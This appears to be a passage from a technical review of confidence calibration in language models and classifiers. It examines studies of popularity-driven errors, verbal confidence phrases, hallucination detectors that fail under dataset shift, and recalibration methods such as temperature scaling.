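Some apparent errors come from faults in the questions or the answer key. Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3 percent of the questions have faults such as ambiguous wording. If a model misses 60 percent of the questions, these faults could account for up to one in twenty of its apparent errors, and could account for a larger share of its confident errors. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) also found wrong labels, an uneven choice of topics and repetitive questions, and made a cleaned version with 1,000 questions.

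### Associations in real models

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence from models trained on real text. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B had to complete 12,293 factual statements, such as ones about where a person was born. A model might give Barack Obama's birthplace as Chicago instead of Honolulu, for example, because his name often occurs with Chicago.

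To find errors of this kind, Cheang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its predictions changed. They called an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors. The table uses AUC to show how well three signals separated each kind of error from correct answers.

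| Signal | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Probe of the final internal state | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |

The probability of the answer did no better than chance at distinguishing associated errors from correct answers. This is partly because associated errors are defined as those that depend on the subject's name at least as much as a typical correct answer does. The results show poor resolution, but they do not show whether calibration is also poor, because Cheang and colleagues did not divide the correct answers in the same way. Their counts therefore do not show how often a strong association leads to a right answer.

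Refusal training had the same weakness as in the surname experiment. After learning to refuse questions that had produced unassociated errors, Llama refused 82 percent of new questions of that kind but only 28 percent of questions that had produced associated errors. That was less than the 29.5 percent it refused of questions it had previously answered correctly. Training directly on associated errors raised the refusal rate for them to only 33 percent.

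Associated errors were more common for well-known subjects. Among the least popular subjects, 5 percent of Llama's answers were correct, 1 percent were associated errors and 94 percent were unassociated errors. Among the most popular, the figures were 52, 14 and 34 percent. Llama was much more accurate about the most popular subjects, but 29 percent of its errors about them were associated errors, which its answer probabilities could not reveal, compared with about 1 percent for the least popular subjects.

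## Language models offered popular wrong answers

Cheang and colleagues sorted errors by how well known the subject of each question was. The popularity of the answer is a separate cue. Someone who doesn't know where a basketball player was born is more likely to be right guessing Chicago than a small town, because more people are born in Chicago.

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, asked six language models who directed a film, who performed a song or where a basketball player was born. They measured an answer's popularity by the number of Wikipedia pages in different languages linked to it. In 14 of the 15 model-topic combinations they analyzed, the typical right answer was more popular than the typical wrong one, so popularity was usually a useful sign that an answer was right.

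The exception was ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) on basketball players. Its wrong answers had a median of 186 linked pages, compared with 75 for the true birthplaces. Only 13 percent of the wrong answers were distinct, apparently because it repeated the same well-known cities.

*Beyond Questions* (2026) found that some newer models also know more about popular subjects. GPT-5.4 produced 24.2% of the reference facts about the least popular entities and 38.7% of those about the most popular. Llama 4 Scout produced less than 9% at every level of popularity.

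### The same questions with different wrong options

*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) introduced PopMCQ, a multiple-choice test of what happens when popularity and truth conflict. The test keeps each question and its right answer fixed and changes only the three wrong options. The 12,210 questions come from four existing datasets, and GPT-4o generated 20 wrong answers for each question. Popularity means Wikipedia page views from 2015 to 2024, scaled so that the most viewed option in each question scores 1. Page views were a reasonable proxy for familiarity, since they had an average correlation of 0.70 with the probability that models gave to each name on its own.

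The table shows averages for 22 open-weight models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, under four of the test's six conditions. MuSiQue is a dataset of 874 questions that require combining several facts.

| Wrong options | Accuracy, all datasets (%) | Accuracy, MuSiQue (%) | Confidence, MuSiQue (%) | Overconfidence, MuSiQue (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 42.5 | 35.3 | 53.0 | 17.7 |
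| All more popular than the right answer | 43.8 | 36.9 | 54.3 | 17.4 |
| All less popular, where possible | 43.3 | 36.5 | 52.3 | 15.8 |
| One very popular and two obscure, with "none of the above" as the right answer | 14.5 | 12.8 | 51.0 | 38.2 |

In the first three conditions, accuracy and confidence hardly differ. Llama 3 8B, for example, answered 44.9, 45.5 and 44.9 percent of the MuSiQue questions correctly. Some models did much better when the wrong options were more popular. On EntityQuestions, the largest dataset, Phi-2's accuracy rose from 45.5 percent with random options to 67.9 percent. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that very famous options may have little to do with the question, which makes them easier to rule out. If so, the averages could hide a pull toward popular options, because the two effects would cancel.

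The third condition is also weaker than it looks, because Abdallah and colleagues used random candidates when a question lacked enough less popular ones. They must have done this often, since on MuSiQue the models' choices were on average slightly more popular than the right answers. That would be impossible if the right answer were always the most popular option.

### Results that follow from the design

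Average confidence was about 0.54 to 0.59 whether the chosen option's popularity was low, medium or high, while accuracy fell from 0.45 for low-popularity options to 0.03 for high-popularity ones. Popularity seems to have become a misleading cue without a matching drop in confidence.

But these figures come from the condition in which every wrong option is more popular than the right one. The most popular option is then always wrong, so a model that chose at random would show nearly the same drop in accuracy. If popularity made models more confident, their confidence should rise with it, but steady confidence is equally consistent with models whose confidence ignores popularity. When the wrong options were random, the correlation between confidence and the popularity of the chosen option was only −0.03 to 0.10 for the 22 models on MuSiQue.

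The same problem affects the correlation between being right and choosing a popular option, which Abdallah and colleagues use as their main measure of bias. When all the wrong options are more popular than the right answer, every error is a choice of a more popular option, so the correlation has to be strongly negative. Falcon-7B was close to guessing on the MuSiQue questions, with an accuracy of 26.1 percent, and had a correlation of −0.868. Llama 3 8B had the same correlation with an accuracy of 45.5 percent. When the wrong options were less popular, Falcon's correlation turned positive, as the other models' did, so the change of sign doesn't show reliance on popularity either.

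Abdallah and colleagues also report that models chose popular wrong answers 66 percent of the time, a figure that comes from DeepSeek-V2-Lite on MuSiQue. The measure is meant to count only the two most popular options, which random guessing would choose 50 percent of the time. But in this condition, this rate and accuracy add up to between 95 and 97 percent for every open model, so the measure seems to have counted nearly every error. Random guessing would be wrong 75 percent of the time.

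Two further checks were meant to separate the effect of popularity from that of ignorance. In the first, five models answered the MuSiQue questions without any options. When the questions they got right were asked again with the correct answer listed among more popular wrong ones, they chose correctly only 52 percent of the time. This is surprisingly low, but without the corresponding figure for random wrong options, we can't tell whether popularity or the multiple-choice format was responsible.

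In the second check, some errors disappeared when the same model saw the less popular options. These errors made up 17.4 percent of all answers on MuSiQue. However, average accuracy was almost the same in the two conditions, so about 17.8 percent of answers must have changed from right to wrong. One would expect changes in both directions from uncertain models that see different options in a different order.

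### Evidence that remains

The experiment's design does not determine accuracy, so changes in accuracy can show an effect of the wrong options' popularity. On MuSiQue, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 65.1 percent with random wrong options to 58.7 percent with more popular ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 62.8 to 55.4 percent, and o1-mini's from 70.1 to 64.5 percent. Each drop is more than twice its standard error. With less popular options, Claude and Gemini scored about two percentage points higher than with random ones. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since released newer models.

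Another condition combined the most popular candidate with two moderately popular ones. On MuSiQue, 21 of the 22 open models were less accurate with these options than with random ones, and the average drop across all 22 was 2.8 points. Three very popular options did not lower accuracy on average, though they should have lowered it at least as much if popularity alone caused the drop. GPT-4o had also rated the more popular candidates as slightly more plausible, with correlations of about 0.2, so plausibility might explain part of these differences.

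The large drop with "none of the above" comes mostly from the models' tendency to avoid that option. They chose it only 11 percent of the time and the very popular name 34 percent of the time. If they had spread the other 89 percent evenly over the three named options, each would have received about 30 percent, so the preference for the popular name is modest. The tendency to avoid "none of the above" varied greatly between models. On MuSiQue, Falcon-7B never chose it, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose it 68.6 percent of the time. A test offering three obscure names and "none of the above" would be a useful comparison.

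Ni and colleagues provide better evidence about confidence because their models answered without being given options. They looked only at wrong answers and measured how often each one appeared in the same Wikipedia articles as the subject of the question. For films and songs, confidence rose with this co-occurrence in all 12 combinations of model and topic, with correlations from 0.14 to 0.66 after accounting for the popularity of the subject and of the answer. For basketball players, confidence had little or no relationship with co-occurrence, perhaps because players and their birthplaces rarely appear together. As in the surname experiment, a strong general association can make a wrong answer look known, although Ni and colleagues did not manipulate the association.

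### Dividing out popularity

Abdallah and colleagues also propose a correction, PopDebias. It treats a model's probability for each option as a product of two parts,

pᵢ ∝ πᵢ × φᵢ,

where πᵢ is a popularity prior, the support an option gets just for being popular, and φᵢ is what the model would believe without it. Dividing pᵢ by πᵢ and rescaling gives φᵢ. In place of exact division, PopDebias multiplies each probability by a weight,

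wᵢ = 1 − b × (popularity of option i ÷ highest popularity among the options),

and then rescales. The number b is the estimated strength of the bias. PopDebias predicts it from the variance of the options' popularity, the highest popularity, the popularity and rank of the model's choice, and the model's confidence. It learns to do so from a small set of questions with known answers, about a tenth of the data, by predicting how much more popular the model's choice is than the right answer. A last step moves all the probabilities toward 25 percent, which lowers confidence without changing the choice.

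Suppose two questions have the same four options. One asks for the capital of Australia, and the other asks which city hosted the 2000 Summer Olympics. Suppose also that b is 0.8. The table leaves out the last step, which would make little difference here.

| Option | Popularity | Weight | Capital, before | Capital, after | Olympics, before | Olympics, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 1.00 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
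| Melbourne | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Canberra | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Perth | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The correction rightly replaces Sydney with Canberra for the first question, but for the second it replaces Sydney, the right answer, with Melbourne. PopDebias cannot treat the two questions differently because all five features that determine b are the same for both.

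Dividing out an option's popularity helps only if popularity is a worse guide to the answer in deployment than the model assumes. Where popular options are more often right, it discards useful evidence. Like the correction for label shift, it requires knowing how the new environment differs from the old one.

In the condition where every wrong option is more popular, PopDebias raised the open models' average accuracy from 43.8 to 75.8 percent. Falcon-7B rose from 26.5 percent, close to chance, to 76.2 percent. Uncovered hidden knowledge can't explain all of that gain, because always choosing the least popular option gives a perfect score in this condition, and the correction can pick up that rule from the questions used to fit b. In the condition with less popular wrong options, average accuracy rose by 2.5 points. A harder test would fit b where popular options are wrong and apply it where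 they are right.

Ni and colleagues' data support the opposite correction. Among answers with similar confidence, the right ones nearly always had higher average co-occurrence with the subject than the wrong ones. When the researchers trained a small network to predict correctness, adding co-occurrence to confidence raised the area under the curve from 0.840 to 0.877. Answers strongly associated with the subject deserved more trust in that environment, even though some were confident errors.

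### Guessing a writer's age from style

Writing style can mislead models in a similar way. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each answer to its writer. The writers were 17, 28 and 45 years old. Formal writing often comes from older people, but here the 17-year-old wrote the most formal answer and the 45-year-old wrote a casual one about hockey tickets. Random guessing would be 33 percent accurate.

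| Model | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence (%) | Correlation of confidence with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94 | 67 | 0.119 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76 | 87 | −0.143 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63 | 64 | −0.015 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35 | 73 | −0.207 |
| GPT-4o | 25 | 86 | −0.273 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23 | 88 | 0.015 |

The correlations combine four versions of the task, and the other columns come from the version without background information. Confidence was unrelated to correctness in two models. In the other three, higher confidence went with lower accuracy, as it did for people on Koriat's misleading items. GPT-5.6 Sol's mean confidence almost equaled its accuracy, but its confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

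Lee chose texts that contradict the stereotype, so the accuracies do not measure how often models misjudge writers in general. With only three texts, one text that a model confidently misreads could also produce a negative correlation. The models differed in whether they could discount the cue. When Lee added a sentence saying that writers may adapt their style to their readers, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 63 to 84 percent, but the three weakest models showed no detectable change.

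## Stated confidence and error detectors moved to new datasets

People who can't check a language model's answer may use the model's confidence as a cue to whether the answer is right. The cue might be a phrase such as "fairly certain", a stated percentage, or a score computed from the model's internal states. Researchers measure how well such a cue predicts correctness on one set of questions, but it may predict better or worse on another.

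### What "fairly certain" is worth

*Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025) defines a phrase's "marker confidence" as the share of answers containing it that are correct. GPT-4o called itself "fairly certain" in 31 answers to a set of yes-or-no questions, and 20 of those answers were right, so the phrase had a marker confidence of 64.5 percent. This definition doesn't depend on what the phrase means to people, so a model could use phrases in odd ways and still be informative, as long as the accuracy of answers containing a given phrase stayed about the same.

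Liu and colleagues gave seven models questions from seven datasets, including ones on medicine, law and arithmetic. On one part of a dataset, they measured how accurate each model's answers were when it used a given phrase to express confidence. They then used that accuracy as the model's confidence when it used the same phrase on other questions. The expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 0.082 on new questions from the same dataset and 0.177 on other datasets. When the models stated their confidence as a number, the ECE was 0.166.

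The comparison with numbers gives the phrases an advantage, because Liu and colleagues recalibrated the phrases by replacing each one with its observed accuracy but used the numbers exactly as the models output them. Numbers corrected in the same way might have done as well or better within a dataset.

A phrase can also become less reliable just because the new questions are harder. Suppose a model says "fairly certain" in 40 percent of its right answers and 20 percent of its wrong ones. On a dataset where it gets 80 percent of the questions right, 89 percent of its "fairly certain" answers are correct. On a dataset where it gets half right, only 67 percent are. The model uses the phrase the same way on both datasets, so this is label shift, with "right" and "wrong" as the labels. Liu and colleagues found that marker confidence rose and fell with a model's accuracy across datasets, with an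 average correlation of 0.76.

Label shift would leave the order of the phrases unchanged, because it multiplies the odds of being right by the same factor for every phrase. But the order changed a great deal, with an average rank correlation between datasets of only 0.21. Chance could explain some of this, since Liu and colleagues included phrases that appeared only ten times, and an accuracy of 75 percent estimated from ten answers has a standard error of 14 points. But the correlation was still 0.21 with only phrases used at least 100 times, for which the standard error is about 4 points. The models therefore seem to use the phrases differently on different datasets.

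Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 newer models on 11 datasets and compared each phrase with the model's internal confidence rather than with the truth. To estimate internal confidence in a sentence, they had the model answer the same question several more times and calculated the share of those answers that did not contradict the sentence. If a model writes "I think" and names the same wrong birthplace every time, its internal confidence is 1, although the phrase's marker confidence is zero.

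Averaged over the models, the average internal confidence for a phrase differed from the confidence of individual sentences with that phrase by 0.12 within a dataset and 0.20 across datasets. Sentences with the same phrase vary in confidence, so some error would remain even if each phrase had the same average in every dataset. The increase is therefore more informative than either figure.

Most models kept the phrases in a fairly stable order across datasets, with rank correlations of 0.68 or more when Liu and Cohan counted the absence of any hedge as a phrase. Without that category, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it hardly changed for Qwen3-1.7B. For many models, then, the presence of a hedge is a more consistent signal across datasets than the choice of hedge.

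A model may also learn expressions of confidence from text that has little to do with the question. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, compared how much two kinds of training examples influenced stated confidence: those that resembled the question and answer, and those that resembled the expression of confidence. Larger models did not rely more than smaller ones on examples that resembled the question and answer.

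### Hard questions and easy questions

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven language models in a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, and found a mean confidence of 88 percent and an accuracy of 79 percent. The models were overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test, where they got 58.6 percent right. Nearly all were underconfident on easier questions about science and reading passages. Studies of people have found the same pattern, known as the hard-easy effect.

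These tests differ in size and in whose answers the models rated, as well as in difficulty. The logic test had only 86 questions after exclusions, so a model's accuracy on it has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. In another test, the models rated answers that the researchers supplied, about half of them deliberately false. Overconfidence there shows that the models believed too many false answers, not that they misjudged their own work.

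Michael and colleagues therefore built LifeEval, which varies difficulty while keeping the task the same. Each question gives a model a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability for any guess. For guesses within one year, the models' confidence averaged 34.2 percent, but the actual probability was 9.6 percent. For guesses within 20 years, confidence averaged 80.5 percent and the actual probability was 92.0 percent.

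| Models | Mean confidence (%) | Mean probability of being right (%) | ECE | Rise in overconfidence per point of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models | 53.5 | 54.2 | 0.037 | 0.17 |
| Six chat models | 66.5 | 52.8 | 0.150 | 0.73 |

Difficulty here means how likely even the best possible guess is to be wrong. Most models' guesses were nearly as good as possible, so a value of 1 in the last column would mean that confidence did not respond to difficulty at all. Claude Haiku 3 had a value of 0.996, while DeepSeek-R1 had 0.053.

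Some of this miscalibration could come from the artifacts that Juslin and colleagues found in studies of people. Linear dependency is not a problem in LifeEval, because difficulty comes from the life tables and luck does not affect the score, but the ends of the scale could matter. Suppose the models reported the right probability except when they gave a random number between 0 and 100 percent. Random answers would have to make up 27 percent of the total to explain the underconfidence at 20 years, but that rate would explain only 11 of the 25 points of overconfidence at one year.

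Michael and colleagues favor regression to the mean as the explanation, with confidence as a noisy signal that responds less to difficulty than accuracy does. This describes the chat models well, but the effect isn't an unavoidable result of the test, since the reasoning models answered the same questions under the same scoring and showed much less of it. Rounding can't explain the difference either. Although 91 percent of the chat models' reports were multiples of 5 percent, rounding to the nearest 5 moves a number by at most 2.5 points.

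The chat models' errors count against the idea that confidence reflects cue validity. The question states the margin, and a wider margin always makes a guess more likely to be correct, so the models had a valid cue that they largely failed to use. Their miscalibration can therefore be explained without a shift in cue validity.

Later tests found the effect in other models, but the models were not always overconfident. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compared 12 models on standard and hard tasks. Every model was overconfident on the hard tasks, by 20 to 63 points. The error was smaller on the standard tasks, where one model was slightly underconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question.

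### Detectors that recognized the task

In the surname experiment, hallucination detectors performed worse as a cue made guesses look more like knowledge. A detector can also fail because it has itself learned to rely on a shortcut cue.

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined detectors on RAGTruth, a dataset of answers that models wrote from supplied material. Human annotators marked the parts that the material did not support. The dataset combines three tasks with very different hallucination rates. The table gives the AUC for ReDeEP, a leading detector, and for simple linear probes, all applied to Llama 2 7B.

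| Task | Answers with hallucinations (%) | AUC, ReDeEP | AUC, linear probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing a business from structured data | 86 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Answering questions | 52 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Summarizing news | 46 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| All three together | – | 0.73 | 0.80 |

Both methods did better on the combined data than on any single task, just as the pneumonia network did better on two hospitals combined than on either one. Dubanowska and colleagues showed that a detector can get such a result just by identifying which task an answer came from. A rule that labeled every business description a hallucination and every other answer sound had an AUC of 0.71 on the combined data, though it would do no better than chance within any one task.

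The business prompts contain data in JSON, a format full of braces and quotation marks. A linear probe of the model's internal states identified these prompts perfectly, so the cue was available to any detector that used those states. This doesn't prove that ReDeEP used the cue, but ReDeEP's weak results within tasks suggest that much of its overall score came from telling the tasks apart.

When the researchers moved the detectors from RAGTruth to SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, the overall AUCs were between 0.48 and 0.55. SQuAD has no JSON task for the detectors to recognize, but its answers were also labeled differently. Another language model decided whether each answer was a hallucination by comparing it with a reference answer, so some of the drop could come from a different definition of error.

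Moving a detector between RAGTruth's own tasks avoids this problem. Logistic regression trained on one task had AUCs of only 0.45 to 0.56 on the others. But with the same settings, its AUCs on new examples of the task it was trained on were only 0.56 to 0.60, so it was only slightly better than chance even before the task changed. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend testing every detector on a dataset it was not trained or tuned on, and comparing it with simple rules based on features of the training data.

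*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) trained detectors on two question-answering datasets and tested them on a third. Neither its new method nor an ordinary linear probe transferred reliably. Xia (2026), in *Identifying Influences on Language Model Trustworthiness*, reports that detectors of AI-written text also do much worse on new subjects, prompts and models. These failures were associated with changes in surface features such as verb tense and pronoun frequency.

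Detectors can still work after smaller changes. *Grounding Probes* (2026) left one of RAGTruth's six answering models out of training at a time and found that the average AUC fell by only 0.003. The tasks stayed the same, however, so a cue such as JSON would have remained valid. *HACK* (2025) provides stronger evidence of transfer. It studied only errors that models make despite knowing the right answer, and its probes for these errors lost less than 5 percent of their performance when the prompts used to provoke the errors changed. This supports Dubanowska and colleagues' advice to look for narrowly defined kinds of hallucination, although changing the prompts is a milder test than changing the dataset.

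### Confidence as willingness to answer

Stated confidence may be an unreliable cue to correctness partly because it reflects a model's commitment to its answer. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had eight models answer questions and state their confidence. Later, each model saw its own answer again and chose whether to show it to an imaginary user or say "I don't know". The models did not know about this choice when they stated their confidence.

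Kumaran calculated how well a model's stated confidence predicted its later choice and how well it predicted whether the answer was right. Across 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and confidence format, the AUC was on average 0.16 higher for the choice than for correctness. For the probability that a model assigned to its answer, the two AUCs did not reliably differ. In the four models that answered without reasoning first, this probability distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, with AUCs of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.51 to 0.68.

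A difference of this kind does not by itself show that stated confidence measures something other than correctness. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model states 90 percent confidence for half of its answers and 60 percent for the rest, and withholds all the 60 percent answers. Its confidence predicts which answers it withholds with an AUC of 1, but predicts correctness with an AUC of only 0.70. The difference is 0.30 even though the model is perfectly calibrated.

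To rule out the possibility that stated confidence is only a noisy estimate of correctness, Kumaran removed from it everything that the answer probability could predict. If that explanation were right, the remainder should have predicted neither the choice nor correctness. In the models that did not reason first, it still predicted the choice (median AUC 0.64) but not correctness (median 0.49). This argument assumes that the answer probability captures most of the evidence about correctness. That assumption is weaker for the reasoning models, where stated confidence predicted correctness better than the answer probability did in four of seven comparisons.

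In an experiment on Gemma 4, Kumaran changed the model's internal state along a direction associated with stated confidence but not with answer probability, and this changed how often the model withheld answers. Stated confidence still carried some information about whether an answer was correct, and every model withheld wrong answers more often than right ones.

Training after the log-loss stage may reward a confident or cautious manner for reasons other than accuracy. Kumaran suggests this as a possible cause but did not test it. Lee cites Xie and colleagues (2026), who found that training on example answers tends to give calibrated confidence, while training on rewards makes models overconfident. If stated confidence partly reflects such training, it doesn't depend on cue validities alone.

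### The same answer measured in another way

A confidence score can also change when the questions and answers stay the same. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, had five open-weight models answer questions from four datasets and state how likely each answer was to be right. They then kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness fixed, and calculated the probability of the answer's words twice, once after the question alone and once after the full prompt that had produced the answer, which also asked for a confidence rating.

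| Measure, averaged over 20 combinations | After the bare question | After the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.149 | 0.732 |
| AUC for correctness | 0.568 | 0.757 |
| ECE | 0.309 | 0.308 |

The average ECE is the same in both columns, but answer probabilities were mostly too low after the bare question and always too high, on average, after the original prompt. The ranking of answers by probability also changed, so rescaling could not make the two sets of scores agree. Stated confidence had an AUC of 0.702, which was higher than the AUC of answer probability in one column and lower in the other.

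Most of the change in ranking came from the instruction rather than from where the answer began. Asking for a short guess, without mentioning confidence, was enough to remove the advantage of stated confidence.

Stated confidence also depends on how an answer is presented. When Kim and Kang gave the models two correct names for the same thing, the models' confidence was on average 11 points higher for the standard name than for the alternative. It was only 6 points higher for the standard answer than for a plausible wrong one. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026), models were more confident in an answer presented as their own than in one attributed to the user. For some wrong answers, confidence was near zero when the answer was attributed to the user but as high as 60 percent when it was presented as the model's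 own.

None of these changes is a validity shift, because the questions and the correct answers stayed the same. Researchers can easily confuse such changes with a validity shift when they change the dataset and the prompt together. Suppose a model's mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.80 on an old dataset. On a new dataset with a new prompt, its mean confidence is 0.90 and its accuracy is 0.70, so it is overconfident by 0.20. To separate the causes, researchers can score the old answers again under the new prompt. If mean confidence in those answers rises to 0.90, the prompt accounts for 0.10 of the overconfidence, because 80 percent of them are still correct. The other 0.10 comes from the new data.

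Grading rules need the same check. When Kim and Kang required an exact match with the reference answer, measured accuracy fell by 11 points on three of the datasets, even though the answers being graded had not changed.

Even the part of the change that comes from the data may reflect only harder questions. One can test this by measuring how often the model uses each phrase or confidence level in its right answers, and separately in its wrong ones, then comparing these frequencies across the two datasets. If they match, the lower accuracy explains the change; otherwise, the model is using the phrase or number differently on the new questions.

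## Recalibrating a model, and training it on several environments

When a shift has made a model's confidence wrong, the easiest fix is to adjust its output probabilities without changing the model itself. This requires a formula for the adjustment and some cases with known answers to fit it to. Whether this works depends on where those cases come from and whether the formula can correct that kind of error.

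### One temperature for every answer

The most widely used formula, temperature scaling, has a single adjustable number, the temperature T. It divides the logit zᵢ of each label i by T before turning the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A temperature T above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it, but the most likely label stays the same. One picks the T that minimizes log loss on a set of labeled cases. With two labels, the formula divides the log odds by T. At T = 2, odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, so a confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.75.

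The two-cue mushroom classifier already has the lowest possible log loss in its training wood, so fitting a temperature there gives 1, which leaves its predictions unchanged in every wood. In the second wood, where cap color has a validity of 0.50, fitting a temperature on local labels gives about 5.3.

| Stem and color | Share of cases | Share correct | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 5.3 |
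|---|---|---|---|---|
| agree | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.964 | 0.65 |
| disagree | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.750 | 0.55 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) falls from 0.357 to 0.20, but confidence is now too low by 0.10 where the cues agree and too high by 0.30 where they disagree. Raising the temperature would worsen the first error, and lowering it would worsen the second. No temperature can bring confidence below 0.5, but the classifier is right on only a quarter of the mushrooms in the second row. In the third wood, where color is reversed, the best temperature is infinite, so the classifier would report 0.5 for every mushroom but classify only 10 percent of them correctly.

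A single temperature T fails here because only one cue has changed. The classifier's log odds are the sum of ln 3 from the stem and ln 9 from color, each with a sign for the answer it favors. In the second wood, the stem's weight should still be ln 3, but color's should be zero. Dividing by T shrinks both weights in proportion, so color always counts twice as much as the stem. A repair has to change the weight of color alone, as PopDebias tries to do for popularity. Platt scaling, which multiplies the log odds by one number and adds another, does no better in this wood because poisonous and edible mushrooms are equally common, which makes zero the best number to add.

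Histogram binning, a more flexible method, would work on this classifier. It would replace 0.964 with 0.75 and 0.75 with 0.25, and with two possible answers, a confidence of 0.25 in one means 0.75 in the other. This works only because each confidence level corresponds to one combination of cues. Suppose another classifier judges half of the mushrooms by color and the other half, whose caps have faded, by smell. Both cues have a training validity of 0.90, so it always reports 0.90. If color becomes useless but smell remains as reliable as before, the classifier is right on 50 percent of the first group and 90 percent of the second. A method that uses only the reported confidence must assign both groups the same number. The best choice is 0.70, which brings the ECE to zero but differs from each group's accuracy by 0.20.

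In medical statistics, logistic recalibration resembles Platt scaling and assumes that the relative effects of the predictors stay the same, as *Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models for Survival and Independence* explains. When those effects differ between samples, researchers may have to re-estimate them individually, according to *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* calls a model weakly calibrated if its intercept and slope are right, and strongly calibrated if its risks are right for every combination of patient characteristics. It describes strong calibration as utopian in practice, but recommends revising individual coefficients to come closer to it.

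### Satellite images under cloud

Developers often have labels only from the old environment. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested temperature scaling under this constraint in *Beyond Accuracy*. They used 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features. Eight had learned from satellite or aerial images, seven from ordinary photographs, and one used random filters. A linear classifier on top of each encoder learned four tasks, such as recognizing types of land. The researchers fitted the temperature on 400 clear images per task, then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or blur at five strengths.

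At the third strength of cloud, average accuracy fell from 84 to 34 percent.

| Encoders trained on | ECE, clear images | ECE, cloud | ECE, cloud, after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | 0.034 | 0.400 | 0.403 |
| Ordinary photographs | 0.038 | 0.241 | 0.251 |

These averages combine decreases and increases in ECE. Under cloud, scaling lowered the ECE by 0.066 for Prithvi, a satellite encoder, but raised it by 0.069 for Swin-Tiny, which had been the best calibrated encoder at that strength. Swin-Tiny was probably underconfident on clear images, so scaling raised its confidence on them and still raised it when accuracy collapsed. Hekler and colleagues' results on ImageNet had suggested the same danger.

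Ensembles of five linear classifiers helped somewhat more. At the same strength of cloud, they lowered the ECE by about 0.04 on average for the satellite encoders and by less than 0.01 for those trained on photographs. Under the heaviest cloud, Prithvi's ensemble did worse than a single classifier. All five members received the same features from the encoder, which may be why they helped less than the ensembles of whole networks that Ovadia and colleagues tested.

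Lehmann and colleagues also replaced the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, which averages over many functions that fit the training data instead of choosing one. This roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud while accuracy stayed similar, but it tripled the ECE on clear images, from 0.036 to 0.108. Lowering confidence on all images would have much the same effect.

Letting the model decline to answer did not solve the problem either. Dropping the least confident 10 percent of answers raised accuracy on clear images, but this gain shrank to nothing as the images became more damaged. Besides being miscalibrated, the model's confidence no longer helped separate correct answers from wrong ones, and temperature scaling cannot fix that.

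The satellite encoders' features changed less under damage than the other encoders' features did, and the satellite encoders' confidence responded less to the change. This may explain why they were worse calibrated.

### Labels from the new environment

A few dozen labels from the new environment can be enough to recalibrate a model if the error is simple. *MedJev* (Lee, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested a medical language model that returns probabilities instead of text. For patients one day into a hospital stay, the model predicted an average risk of death of 31.2 percent, but 2.6 percent died. It ranked patients well, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.926. Platt scaling with 50 local labels reduced the ECE from 0.286 to about 0.03. With 200 labels, the ECE was between 0.014 and 0.064 across five prediction tasks.

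The ECE for 50 labels is less impressive than it looks, because a model that gave every patient a risk of zero would have an ECE of 0.026. Fifty patients include only about one death on average, and often none, so they provide little information for fitting the formula to patients at high risk.

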